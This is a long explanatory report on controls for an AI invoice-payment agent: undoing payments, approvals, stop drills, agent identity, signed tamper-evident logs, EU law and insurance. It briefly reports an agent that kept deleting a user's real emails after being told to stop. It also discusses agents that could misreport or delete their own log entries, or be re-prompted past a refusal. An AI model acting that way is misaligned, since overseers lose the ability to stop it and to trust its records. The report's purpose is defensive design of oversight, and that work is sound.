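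The remedy is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a method that gives each request a stable identity and keeps a permanent record of its completion. The harness could label the payment "invoice 118, payment 1". If the payment system receives that label again, it returns the original result and moves no money. The model must not invent a new label for each attempt, or the payment system will treat the retry as a new payment.

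When nothing can restore the earlier state, the company can compensate by taking a further action that makes up for the mistake. Database engineers developed this approach in the 1980s under the name "saga". They split a long job into small steps and pair each with an action that counters it. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, marks the bill as paid and emails a confirmation, the company compensates in reverse order by sending a correction, reopening the bill and asking for the money back. The supplier may refuse. If it agrees, the company ends up close to where it started, but has lost time and perhaps a bank fee.

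*POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares compensating actions when it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for these actions, and the model may make them up. For an invoice agent, programmers should write the few compensating actions in advance. Each action also needs its own authorisation, as in *Agent libOS*, because otherwise an attacker could steal money by asking for a "refund".

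Few agent systems offer any of this. Of 435 works that *Always-On Agents* examined, 27 provide a way to roll back.

No form of compensation can undo disclosure. If the agent emails Brandt Paper's prices to a competitor, the company can delete its own copy and ask the competitor to do the same, but the people who read the email still know the prices. A backup doesn't help, because the company never lost the data. The company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it can't do that with prices and contract terms, so the check has to come before the agent sends the email.

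### Whether an approval is still valid

A clerk's approval can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Suppose the clerk approves a payment at 10 am, the purchasing department cancels the order at 11, and the agent pays at 2 pm, relying on the original approval. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn about a similar problem with permissions, in which a system checks access only once, at startup, and an attacker later exploits the outdated permission.

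*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes four ways this can go wrong for an agent that orders supplies. Another program may change the stock figures the agent used. A vendor's certificate may be unaltered but revoked by its issuer. A manager may withdraw approval while the agent's account can still write to the database. The agent may also record "order placed" before the database confirms the order, which then fails.

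An ordinary database transaction prevents conflicting changes to the data it manages, but it can't check whether a certificate, a spending policy or an approval held elsewhere is still valid. Therefore, He and Yu's system records everything the agent relied on, including the version of each item. When it commits a change, it locks the relevant records, obtains guarantees about outside items where it can, and checks all the items together. It holds the locks and guarantees until the change is permanent, so the items they cover can't change between the check and the payment.

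The strict version of the check passes only if every value the agent used is unchanged. A looser version accepts some changes if the action is still consistent with the current facts and policy. For invoices, the company could use the looser version when somebody corrects a delivery note, and require a new approval if the account, amount or order changes.

The prototype prevented every failure the researchers introduced and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds per commitment, so the delay is too small to justify skipping the check. It is harder to make the list of inputs complete and to get every program that writes to the records to respect the locks. A simpler version would still help the invoice company: it could tie each approval to one invoice, account, amount and order version, let the approval expire after a day, and have the gate recheck all four details just before paying.

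### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

An agent may not stop when asked. Yan reports that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. The stop control therefore has to work outside the model, for example by ending the harness's process and having the gate refuse further calls.

OpenAI treats stopping a task and revoking its credentials as separate operations, because doing one may not accomplish the other. Ending the task may not cancel a credential the agent has already passed to another service. Revoking the credential doesn't stop work already under way, such as a payment the bank has accepted. OpenAI recommends practising responses to incidents, including a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before giving an agent broad autonomy.

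A drill for the invoice agent could use a test copy of the payment system, invented suppliers and credentials that last ten minutes:

1. Start a batch of 20 bills, with one payment waiting for delayed settlement and one credential held by a separate test program.
2. Stop the task but don't revoke anything. The agent should make no more calls. Have the test program try its credential, which will probably still work.
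3. Start a new batch and revoke its credentials without stopping the task. New payments should fail. Note what the agent still does, such as sending emails through another account.
4. Do both, then cancel the waiting payment and check that the stock-ordering agent has stopped acting on entries from the batch.
5. In a fresh run, simulate a compromised tool that tries to send a fake supplier list to an outside address the company owns. Check that nothing arrives, then disable the tool.
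6. Repair the records, and have the person responsible decide whether the agent may restart.

The team should time each step. If the agent releases a payment every 30 seconds, 24 more will go out during a 12-minute response unless the daily limit stops them first. The team should also run the drill at night or during a holiday, when the only person who knows how to revoke the credentials may be asleep. OpenAI would let software carry out only containment steps that people have approved in advance, and would leave serious or unclear cases to people.

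### What approval and recovery cost

At $40 an hour, reviewing all 2,000 actions costs $4,000 a day and reviewing 5% costs $200. Waiting can cost more than the review. Yu and colleagues found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests sat in a queue. An accounts department with a queue like that would miss payment dates and early-payment discounts.

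The agent also gets less done when people must approve its work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, though keener users may have been more likely to switch to it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Recovery also takes resources and time. Snapshots need storage, delayed settlement slows every legitimate payment, and someone has to keep testing the compensating actions as the tools change. This is easier to justify for common actions. If a clerk spends three minutes approving each of 50 vendor-record corrections a day, a tested way to undo them could save up to two and a half hours a day, less the time spent checking a sample afterwards.

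## Making the agent's actions demonstrable

To undo an agent's mistake, a company first has to find out what the agent did, and an auditor may ask about the same action months later. An operator who promises to make every action demonstrable could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim about a payment | What can establish it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | An identity for the agent and a record of who delegated the task | Whether the agent did what that person wanted |
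| What the agent did | A signed record in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
| That it was permitted | The task, the version of the rules and the facts the policy gate used | Whether the rules were adequate and the facts true |
| That it was correct | Orders, delivery notes and supplier statements from outside the agent | Any errors in those records |

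Suppose Brandt Paper bills the company $3,200 for 40 boxes of paper but delivers only 30. An accounts clerk, M. Ortiz, asked the agent to process the bill, the gate's rules allowed the payment, and the agent paid it. The company can prove each of these steps, but it has still overpaid by $800. More secure records of the payment would not reveal the error, because finding it requires comparing the bill with what is in the warehouse. The agent can also pay exactly what the company owes without permission to do so.

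### Why the agent needs its own identity

The quickest way to connect an agent to a payment system is to give it an employee's login. The payment system then records "M. Ortiz" whether Ortiz, the agent or a thief made the payment. The company also can't give the agent a lower payment limit than Ortiz has, or cut off its access without locking Ortiz out.

In *Back to the Future*, two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write that people now commonly share their credentials with agents. This is especially harmful in finance, which depends on evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny an action later (non-repudiation). They recommend giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating it. The tie matters because an agent is not a legal entity and can't answer for its actions. Chan and colleagues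 compare it to a car's licence plate, which leads to a responsible person without displaying their name.

There is less agreement about what should have an identity. Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each instance, a running copy of the agent with its own user, history and tools. OpenAI combines identifiers for the software's components, the running copy, the task and the session. The extra detail is useful in an investigation. If Tuesday's copy of the invoice agent read a malicious email, the company needs to separate the payments that copy made from those made by Monday's copy.

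A delegation chain records who authorised an agent, for which task, and to whom the agent passed part of it. For one bill, it might look like this:

```
Finance director -> M. Ortiz:       pay bills up to $10,000
M. Ortiz         -> invoice agent:  process invoice 118, until 10:32
Invoice agent    -> reading agent:  extract the details from one PDF
```

Permissions should only get narrower along the chain. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a recording system that enforces this. An agent can pass another agent only part of its own remaining permissions, and only people can create agents. If the reading agent above tried to make a payment, the chain would show that nobody had given it the authority.

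### Proposed identity standards

The most detailed proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), treats an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that has to identify itself to other programs. It reuses existing standards, mainly SPIFFE, which gives programs unique names and short-lived credentials, and OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access without sharing a password.

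Each agent gets exactly one identifier, such as `spiffe://company.example/invoice-agent`. A provisioning service checks the program and the computer it runs on, then issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The agent's software uses the key to prove its identity to other services, so knowing the identifier isn't enough to impersonate the agent. When the agent acts for a person, the access decision also takes that person's identity into account, and the audit trail records it.

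The draft leaves out the step that turns a request such as "process this week's bills" into specific permissions. It therefore does more to show who acted than to show whether the action was part of the task. Showing that an action was part of the task still depends on the company's own task templates.

None of these proposals was a finished standard as of December 2026. Kasselman and colleagues last revised their draft in July. By 9 September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own.

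NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards apply to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a session description in Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which calls the demonstration "planned". On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), NIST still invites comments on whether a demonstration is the best approach.

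The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues propose are further from use. They would work across companies and link helper agents to the agent that created them, which an OAuth token can't do. But Chan and colleagues leave open what an ID should contain and when it should identify the user.

A company can already identify its own invoice agent, because SPIFFE and OAuth work inside a business. Consumer agents are harder to identify. An online shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password.

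### The receipt for one payment

An action receipt is a signed record of one action, the authority for it, the rule applied and the result. Errico's specification, AARM, requires one for every action, including those the gate refuses. The receipt for invoice 118 could contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | Source of the entry | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | M. Ortiz, accounts | Login service | That nobody else was using Ortiz's session |
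| Agent | Invoice agent, running copy 7f2c, using the payables service account | Identity service | That nobody had misled this copy |
| Task and permissions | Process invoice 118; one payment; expires 10:32 | Task token | That Ortiz would have wanted this payment |
| Action | Pay Brandt Paper $3,200, account ending 9020, at 10:06 | The tool call, as the gate received it | That the money arrived |
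| Context | Fingerprints of the bill, the order and the vendor record | Gate | That these documents are true |
| Decision | Allowed under payment rules, version 12; the day's total rises from $12,400 to $15,600 | Gate | That the rules are adequate |
| Approval | None required | Gate | That a person looked at the payment |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Payment system | That the payment can no longer fail |
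| Signature | A code made with the gate's private key | Gate | That the entries were true when the gate signed them |

As with the approval request, ordinary software should fill in these fields. The company can also keep the model's explanation for the payment, but should label it as model-written, since the explanation may be wrong even when the payment is right.

The decision field needs more than the word "allowed". An auditor who has version 12 of the rules, the vendor record and the earlier total can rerun the check and should get the same answer, which is much stronger evidence that the payment was permitted than the word alone. An auditor can't check a second model's decision this way.

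For a payment above $10,000, the approval field would contain the approver's name, decision and time. This shows that someone clicked "pay", but not that they read the request.

The gate should write the receipt in two parts, one before it releases the payment and one when the result arrives. If it wrote the whole receipt at the end, a crash after the payment was released could leave no receipt. With two parts, a crash between them leaves an unfinished receipt, and a clerk can ask the bank what happened.

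### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

The gate digitally signs each receipt with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the receipt hasn't changed since. Errico requires auditors to be able to run this check offline. The gate also has to write every receipt in one standard format, because the check would fail if the same fields were in a different order.

A signature can't reveal that someone has deleted a whole receipt, because the remaining receipts still pass the check. To detect deletions, the log has to connect its entries, which it can do with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash from an input of any length, and even a tiny change to the input produces a different hash.

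In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone removes the receipt for invoice 118, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. But an administrator who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash or cut off the most recent entries. The company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. A chain is also slow to check, since confirming one old receipt means working through every entry between it and the hash the auditor holds.

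A Merkle tree makes this much faster. With eight receipts, the software hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root. The auditor keeps the root. To prove that receipt 3 is in the log, the company provides:

- receipt 3 itself
- the hash of receipt 4
- the combined hash of receipts 1 and 2
- the combined hash of receipts 5 to 8.

The auditor combines these in order and checks that the result equals the root. The other seven receipts stay private. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An invoice agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would fill a log of that size in about 17 months.

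A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, so nobody has changed the earlier entries. Certificate Transparency, the public system that records website certificates, uses both kinds of proof. These proofs don't stop a company from keeping two logs and showing a different one to each auditor. Zhang notes that the auditors can detect this only if they compare roots or if the company has to publish them.

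A hash hides a receipt only if the contents are hard to guess. A supplier who saw the hash of a neighbouring receipt could hash likely combinations of names and amounts until one matched. Adding a long random number to each receipt before hashing it prevents this.

### AARM and the "Right to History" kernel

Unlike AARM, PunkGo is working software. Its core, a small program Zhang calls a kernel, checks each action an agent submits and adds it to a Merkle tree. Both systems treat the model as untrusted, but they record different things.

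| | AARM | PunkGo |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be trustworthy | The checking software, its keys, its rules and the people who write them, and the underlying computers | The kernel, the computer's hardware and SHA-256 |
| What it records | The request before it runs, then the outcome | For a command, what the agent reports after running it |
| Refused actions | Recorded, with the reason | Not recorded by default |
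| Added delay | No measurements | Median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action |

PunkGo's records are only as accurate as the agent's reports. When an agent runs a command, it submits hashes of the input and output, and the kernel checks their format but not whether the command ran. An agent could therefore report a payment it never made or leave out one it did. Zhang acknowledges this and argues that a permanent record of who claimed what is still useful in a dispute. For payments, AARM's approach is better because the gate handles the request itself. A company could combine the two by storing the gate's receipts in a tree like PunkGo's.

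Leaving refused actions out of the log is also a poor choice for an accounts department, since ten refused attempts to change bank details in one night would be the clearest sign of an attack. Zhang argues that charging each attempt to the agent's budget limits such probing, but in the steps the paper describes, the kernel rejects a forbidden action before charging anything. Zhang does offer refusal logging as an optional extension.

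To test whether PunkGo detects tampering, Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, and the entry then failed the check against the original root. This check works only if someone has kept that root. An administrator with full rights could stop the kernel, rewrite the entries and build a new tree, and PunkGo has no defence against this. Its security arguments are also outlines that no proof checker has verified.

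The delays were measured on a desktop computer and would add at most about 13 milliseconds to a bill that takes ten tool calls. However, the tests started with empty logs. PunkGo reloads all the earlier hashes whenever it adds an entry, so it gets slower as the log grows, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries as impractical. Producing one proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries in the log, a size the invoice agent would reach in five days. Loading only the hashes that each step needs would fix the slowdown, but the published figures don't show how the system would perform after a year.

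### Proving which program ran

An auditor who trusts a receipt also trusts that the gate was running the right program. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of that. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the computer's administrator can't change. When the program loads, the processor computes its hash. An auditor can send a random number, and the processor signs that number together with the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the hash matches the version of the gate that the auditor reviewed, the right program is running. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

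Zhang lists attestation as future work that would protect PunkGo against a dishonest administrator. Kasselman and colleagues let a provisioning service require attestation before it issues a credential, but don't make this mandatory. With attestation, the company has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a gate with a bad rule will still allow bad payments.

A company could instead ask for a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input. Proof systems turn the whole computation into equations and produce a short proof that they all hold. The proof is quick to check, but producing it takes far more computation than producing a receipt, which needs one signature and a few dozen hashes. The work of producing a proof grows with every arithmetic operation the model performs, and a model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each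 token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 100 trillion operations to write a 500-token reply.

zkLLM, a research system from 2024, took a little under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. That is more than half a million times as long as PunkGo takes to log an action. Newer systems are probably faster, but the leading models are probably much larger too.

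Such a proof would add little for the invoice company even if it were free. It would show that the model proposed the payment, which the receipt already records. If the model had proposed the payment because of a forged bill, the proof would still be valid. The proof would be more useful to a customer who suspects an AI provider of running a cheaper model than the one advertised.

### Keeping the log away from the agent

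An agent that can edit its own log can destroy evidence without intending to deceive anyone, for example by removing what look like duplicate entries after a failed connection. An attacker who controls the agent can do it deliberately. The agent should therefore have no credentials for the log. The gate should be able to add entries but not delete them, and someone who doesn't run the agent should manage the storage. Ordinary system logs are often weaker. Zhang notes that Linux's standard audit log is a plain text file that an administrator can silently edit.

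Even a perfect log contains only the actions that reached it. Each of the places where Errico suggests putting the gate can miss some:

| Where the recording happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands |
| Code inside the agent's software | Tools called by code that skips the check, and tools added later |
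| The operating system | The meaning of an action, and the contents of encrypted traffic |
| The AI provider's own service | Anything the provider doesn't send through the check |

If the invoice agent found a working password for the bank's website and paid someone there, the gate's log would not show the payment, even though the log would still be complete, correctly signed and consistent with every earlier root.

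The company can find such a payment only by checking records that the agent and the gate don't control. The bank statement is the best one, since every payment on it should have a receipt, and every receipt for a completed payment should have a line on the statement. The mail server's records can reveal unlogged emails, and the supplier database can keep its own list of who read what. OpenAI recommends combining the gateway's records with those from the harness and from the computer the agent runs on, because each covers something the others don't.

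This comparison works less well for leaks than for payments. If the agent sends prices out through a channel that keeps no records, the company has nothing to compare with its log.

### What the records expose

A log detailed enough to explain every payment is also an attractive target for thieves, because it contains suppliers' bank details and prices and a minute-by-minute account of what Ortiz asked for and approved. AARM increases the risk by requiring each receipt to include the action's full details and the context accumulated by then. OpenAI recommends keeping references and details of decisions while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

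The log can store a hash of the bill instead of the bill itself. The company still has to keep the bill elsewhere, because the hash can confirm that a document is the original but can't reproduce it. The company can then apply stricter access rules to the documents than to the log.

Selective disclosure also lets the company reveal a single field of a receipt. The gate adds a separate random number to each field, hashes each one, and signs the list of hashes. To show a tax inspector the amount but not the supplier, the company reveals the amount and its random number, and gives only the hashes of the other fields. The inspector can confirm that the amount belongs to the signed receipt. The inspector should choose which fields to see, because the company could otherwise hide the awkward ones.

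A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with requests to delete personal data. Zhang proposes encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the data must be deleted, though PunkGo doesn't yet implement this. The tree still passes its checks because its hashes cover the encrypted text. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted data, and it destroys evidence that the company may later need or be legally required to keep.

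Identifiers create a privacy problem. If an agent uses the same ID everywhere, the services it deals with can combine their records and work out what its user does. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records of an agent's activity could also help attackers pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on websites the agent often visits. But linking records across services also makes an ID useful to investigators, so a design that prevents it would lose some of that benefit.

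One compromise is to use a different ID with each service and have a trusted intermediary keep the list that connects them. The intermediary would reveal a user's identity only under agreed conditions, such as a legal claim. Another is to prove that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who. Using a single ID would do little harm to the invoice company, since its suppliers already know who pays them, but it could seriously harm someone who uses an agent to research an illness or contact a journalist.

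### Storage, delay and records nobody reads

Small receipts take up little storage. At 4 kilobytes each, 2,000 receipts a day come to about 3 gigabytes a year, and the Merkle tree adds less than 50 megabytes. Copying all the earlier context into each receipt takes much more space. If each step of a fifty-step reconciliation adds 4 kilobytes of context, the fifty receipts take up about 5 megabytes, compared with 200 kilobytes if each piece is stored once.

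The delay is also small for an agent that pays bills. Errico suggests that very busy systems sign receipts in batches or after the action has run. The company should avoid both methods for payments, because a crash could lose the receipts for money that has already left the account.

The larger burden is reading the records, and nobody will read 2,000 receipts a day. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. One study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A company that advertises a tamper-evident log but never reads it could mislead its customers in a similar way.

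Software can do most of the reading. Each morning it could check the signatures and the root, then give a clerk a short list of:

- payments on the bank statement that have no receipt
- receipts that have no result
- bills for more goods than the warehouse received
- repeated refusals involving the same supplier.

The third check would have caught the missing ten boxes, and it relies more on the warehouse's count than on the agent's log. The company can test the rest by picking one payment a month and asking someone outside the accounts department to work out, from the records alone, who requested it, what the agent did, which rule allowed it and whether the company owed the money. If that takes two days, the records need improving before an auditor asks for them.

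## Standards, legal duties and insurance

The invoice company makes most of the commitments described so far only to itself, and it could drop any of them in a busy week. Suppliers, customers and banks have more reason to rely on a commitment if someone outside the accounts department can check it and act on a breach.

### How a commitment becomes binding

One commitment from the earlier sections is that a clerk phones the supplier before the company pays into a changed bank account. This commitment can take six forms, which differ in who can check that the company keeps it and what a breach costs.

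| Form | How the phone call becomes a duty | Who can check | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal rule | The finance manual requires it | Managers and internal auditors | Discipline or a change of process; outsiders usually have no claim |
| Contract | The company promises it to a business partner | The partner, as far as the contract gives it access | Damages, often up to a cap, or the end of the contract |
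| Standard | The company declares that it follows a standard that includes the call | A certifier, if there is one | Loss of the certificate |
| Audit | An auditor samples changed accounts and looks for a record of each call | The auditor | A critical report, which customers and banks may act on |
| Insurance condition | The policy covers payment fraud only if somebody made the call | The insurer, usually after a loss | The insurer may refuse to pay |
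| Law | A statute or regulator requires it | The regulator or a court | Fines, orders or damages |

A voluntary standard can become binding if a contract or law refers to it. A US company also risks action by the Federal Trade Commission for deceptive practices if it advertises a commitment and doesn't keep it.

The insurance condition is easy to overlook because nobody may check it for years. The company may not discover that its clerks stopped making the calls until it claims for a loss.

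### Dividing responsibility for the invoice agent

Four parties can cause the agent to fail, and each controls something the others can't fix.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, model updates, published tests | Accurate test results and notice of changes | An update makes the model easier to fool |
| Platform operator | Harness, policy gate, credentials, logs | Enforcing the limits the company sets | The gate stops counting the daily total |
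| Tool supplier | The payment connector and its description | A tool that works as described, and notice of new functions | An update adds a currency field without warning |
| Deploying company | Tasks, limits, vendor records, clerks | Sensible limits and proper review | Nobody phones the supplier about a changed account |

EU law divides responsibility in a similar way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, the law regulates the model and the system around it separately. The model's developer, the system's provider and the company that uses the system (the deployer) each have their own duties. A company that builds its own agent can be both provider and deployer.

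None of this settles who pays for a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises practitioners to assume that the deployer is liable unless a contract explicitly says otherwise. That assumption is sensible, although a court might disagree. Even a contract that assigns liability to the platform's operator may not cover the full loss. Suppose the deployer pays $2,000 a month for the platform and the contract caps the operator's liability at a year's fees. If the operator's gate fails and the agent loses $45,000 overnight, the deployer can recover at most $24,000 from the operator.

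The division of responsibility is also unsettled when several parties have to respond to an incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

### When the provider runs the agent

Many companies will buy the invoice agent as a service. The provider then runs the harness, the gate and the logs, and the customer may see only a settings page with a box for the payment limit. The customer can't read the gate's code or confirm that revoked credentials have stopped working.

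The company can partly replace that access with contract terms. It should ask for:

- notice before the model, tools or rules change
- its own copy of every action receipt, in a format that other software can read
- a deadline for reporting incidents
- a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the provider's support desk
- permission to test the controls.

An independent auditor's report helps too, but the company has to check what it covers. Some reports describe only how the provider designed its controls, while others also include tests of whether the controls worked over several months. Either kind may exclude the agent and cover only the data centre.

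The company can run some tests without access to the provider's system. In a test account, it can ask the agent to pay an unregistered vendor or exceed the limit, and see whether the payment goes through. If it doesn't, the company still can't tell whether the gate or the model stopped it, and a model that refused once might agree if asked differently.

The company should therefore keep at least one limit that the provider can't change. Its bank may be able to cap daily transfers or require a second approval from a clerk, and the company can compare the bank statement with the provider's receipts. A limit at the bank still works if the provider's entire platform fails or an attacker takes it over.

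### What NIST has published

NIST, the US standards institute, is the most active public body in this field, but as of December 2026 none of its work on agents was binding on private companies. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which began in February, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry-written standards, open protocols, and research on identity and security.

NIST also asked the public how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. They also agreed that existing security principles still apply but need adapting. The most common request was to extend existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing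 AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

NIST has started but not finished adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI agents. The catalogue is mandatory for federal agencies and popular with companies. NIST plans "overlays", which adapt it to particular uses, for single agents and for groups of agents. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, has an annotated outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. The project's new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a search for "AI agent" will miss some of the newest documents.

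The identity project described in the last section is still at the stage of blog posts and public comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series, appeared on 27 October. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments open until 18 December. A taxonomy gives companies and auditors common terms but doesn't specify which controls to use.

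These documents may still affect a company that never reads them. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks frequently influence procurement standards and what regulators expect, especially in regulated sectors such as finance. A bank could make an overlay binding on its suppliers by requiring it in their contracts.

### The standing of the six agencies' guidance

The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is also advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six agencies involved, presents it as recommendations (CISA, 2026). A company doesn't break the law by ignoring them, and no agency will inspect its invoice agent for compliance.

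The guidance could still matter if a customer sued for negligence after a loss. The customer could point out that six agencies from five countries had publicly warned against broad permissions, and that the company had given its agent full access to the payment system anyway. A court wouldn't have to treat the guidance as the standard of reasonable care, but the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. This is another reason for the company to record why it departed from the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, and which controls it relied on instead.

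### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which probably don't include an ordinary invoice agent that matches bills to orders. Nannini and colleagues find that an accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness, which under the Act means the creditworthiness of individuals. An invoice agent could therefore be high-risk if it also decides whether a self-employed customer may pay in instalments.

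The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people, so an agent that emails a supplier's staff may have to make clear that it is an AI. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

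The high-risk duties come later than many compliance guides state. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for uses such as credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028. Three of the duties correspond closely to the commitments:

- **Record-keeping.** The system must log events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, although a financial auditor may ask about a payment much later than that.
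- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign people who have the training and authority to do so.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must perform well enough for its purpose and resist attempts to manipulate it.

Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

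Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether agents can meet the oversight duty. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats a person's logged decision to approve or reject an action as exactly what the Act envisages, provided the system asks at the right moments. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that the Act assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Both can be right about the invoice agent, because a clerk can stop a payment held until the next day but can't recall an email. The experiments on approval suggest that a company could satisfy the wording of this duty with a clerk who approves nearly everything.

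It is also hard to know in advance what regulators will accept. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, would treat an orchestrator and its sub-agents as one system. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow them. The technical standards meant to turn the duties into specifications are late. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, only the draft on quality management had completed its public enquiry, and most of the others were confidential working documents.

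Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. This is close to the inventory we recommended earlier for practical reasons.

### Who is liable for what an agent does

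Courts have mostly held companies responsible for what the automated software they use does, though the best-known cases involve simpler systems than today's agents. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would extend easily to an agent that promises a supplier early payment.

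A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to undo an automated deal. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused trading programs to buy from a firm called B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld a finding that this broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether B2C2 had known about a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. That approach works for fixed code but would be much less useful for an agent that decides what to do after reading an email, since nobody chose that action beforehand.

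Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If the invoice agent renews the document-signing subscription, the company may therefore have to pay for it. The software's supplier can also be sued. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which screens applications for employers, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide in that ruling whether Workday was liable.

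The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data caused by a defect, without proving negligence. A company can't use the directive to recover a misdirected payment, so it still depends on its contracts for that.

### What insurers cover and exclude

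Insurers have begun to exclude some AI losses. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) describes an "ISO insurance exclusion wave", though it cites this to support its own campaign for behavioural safety rules. ISO here is the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many US insurers use. Since January 2026 it has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Because the clauses are optional, two companies with the same type of policy may have different cover.

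General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, so they would rarely cover money sent to a thief anyway. The company needs crime or cyber insurance for that, and the wording of those policies has led to lawsuits even when a person made the payment. In 2016, a US appeals court ruled that "computer fraud" cover did not apply when the oil company Apache paid about $7 million to criminals who had phoned and emailed to change a supplier's bank details. In 2018, another appeals court, considering a different policy under a different state's law, ruled that similar cover did apply to a Michigan toolmaker that had lost about $834,000 after false emails from a supposed supplier.

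Using an agent also makes coverage less certain, because some policies cover transfers made by a deceived employee, and an insurer could argue that an agent is not an employee. Many policies also require the company to confirm changed bank details by phoning a number already on file. The gate's 30-day hold on changed accounts would help meet that condition, as long as the receipts show that a clerk made the call.

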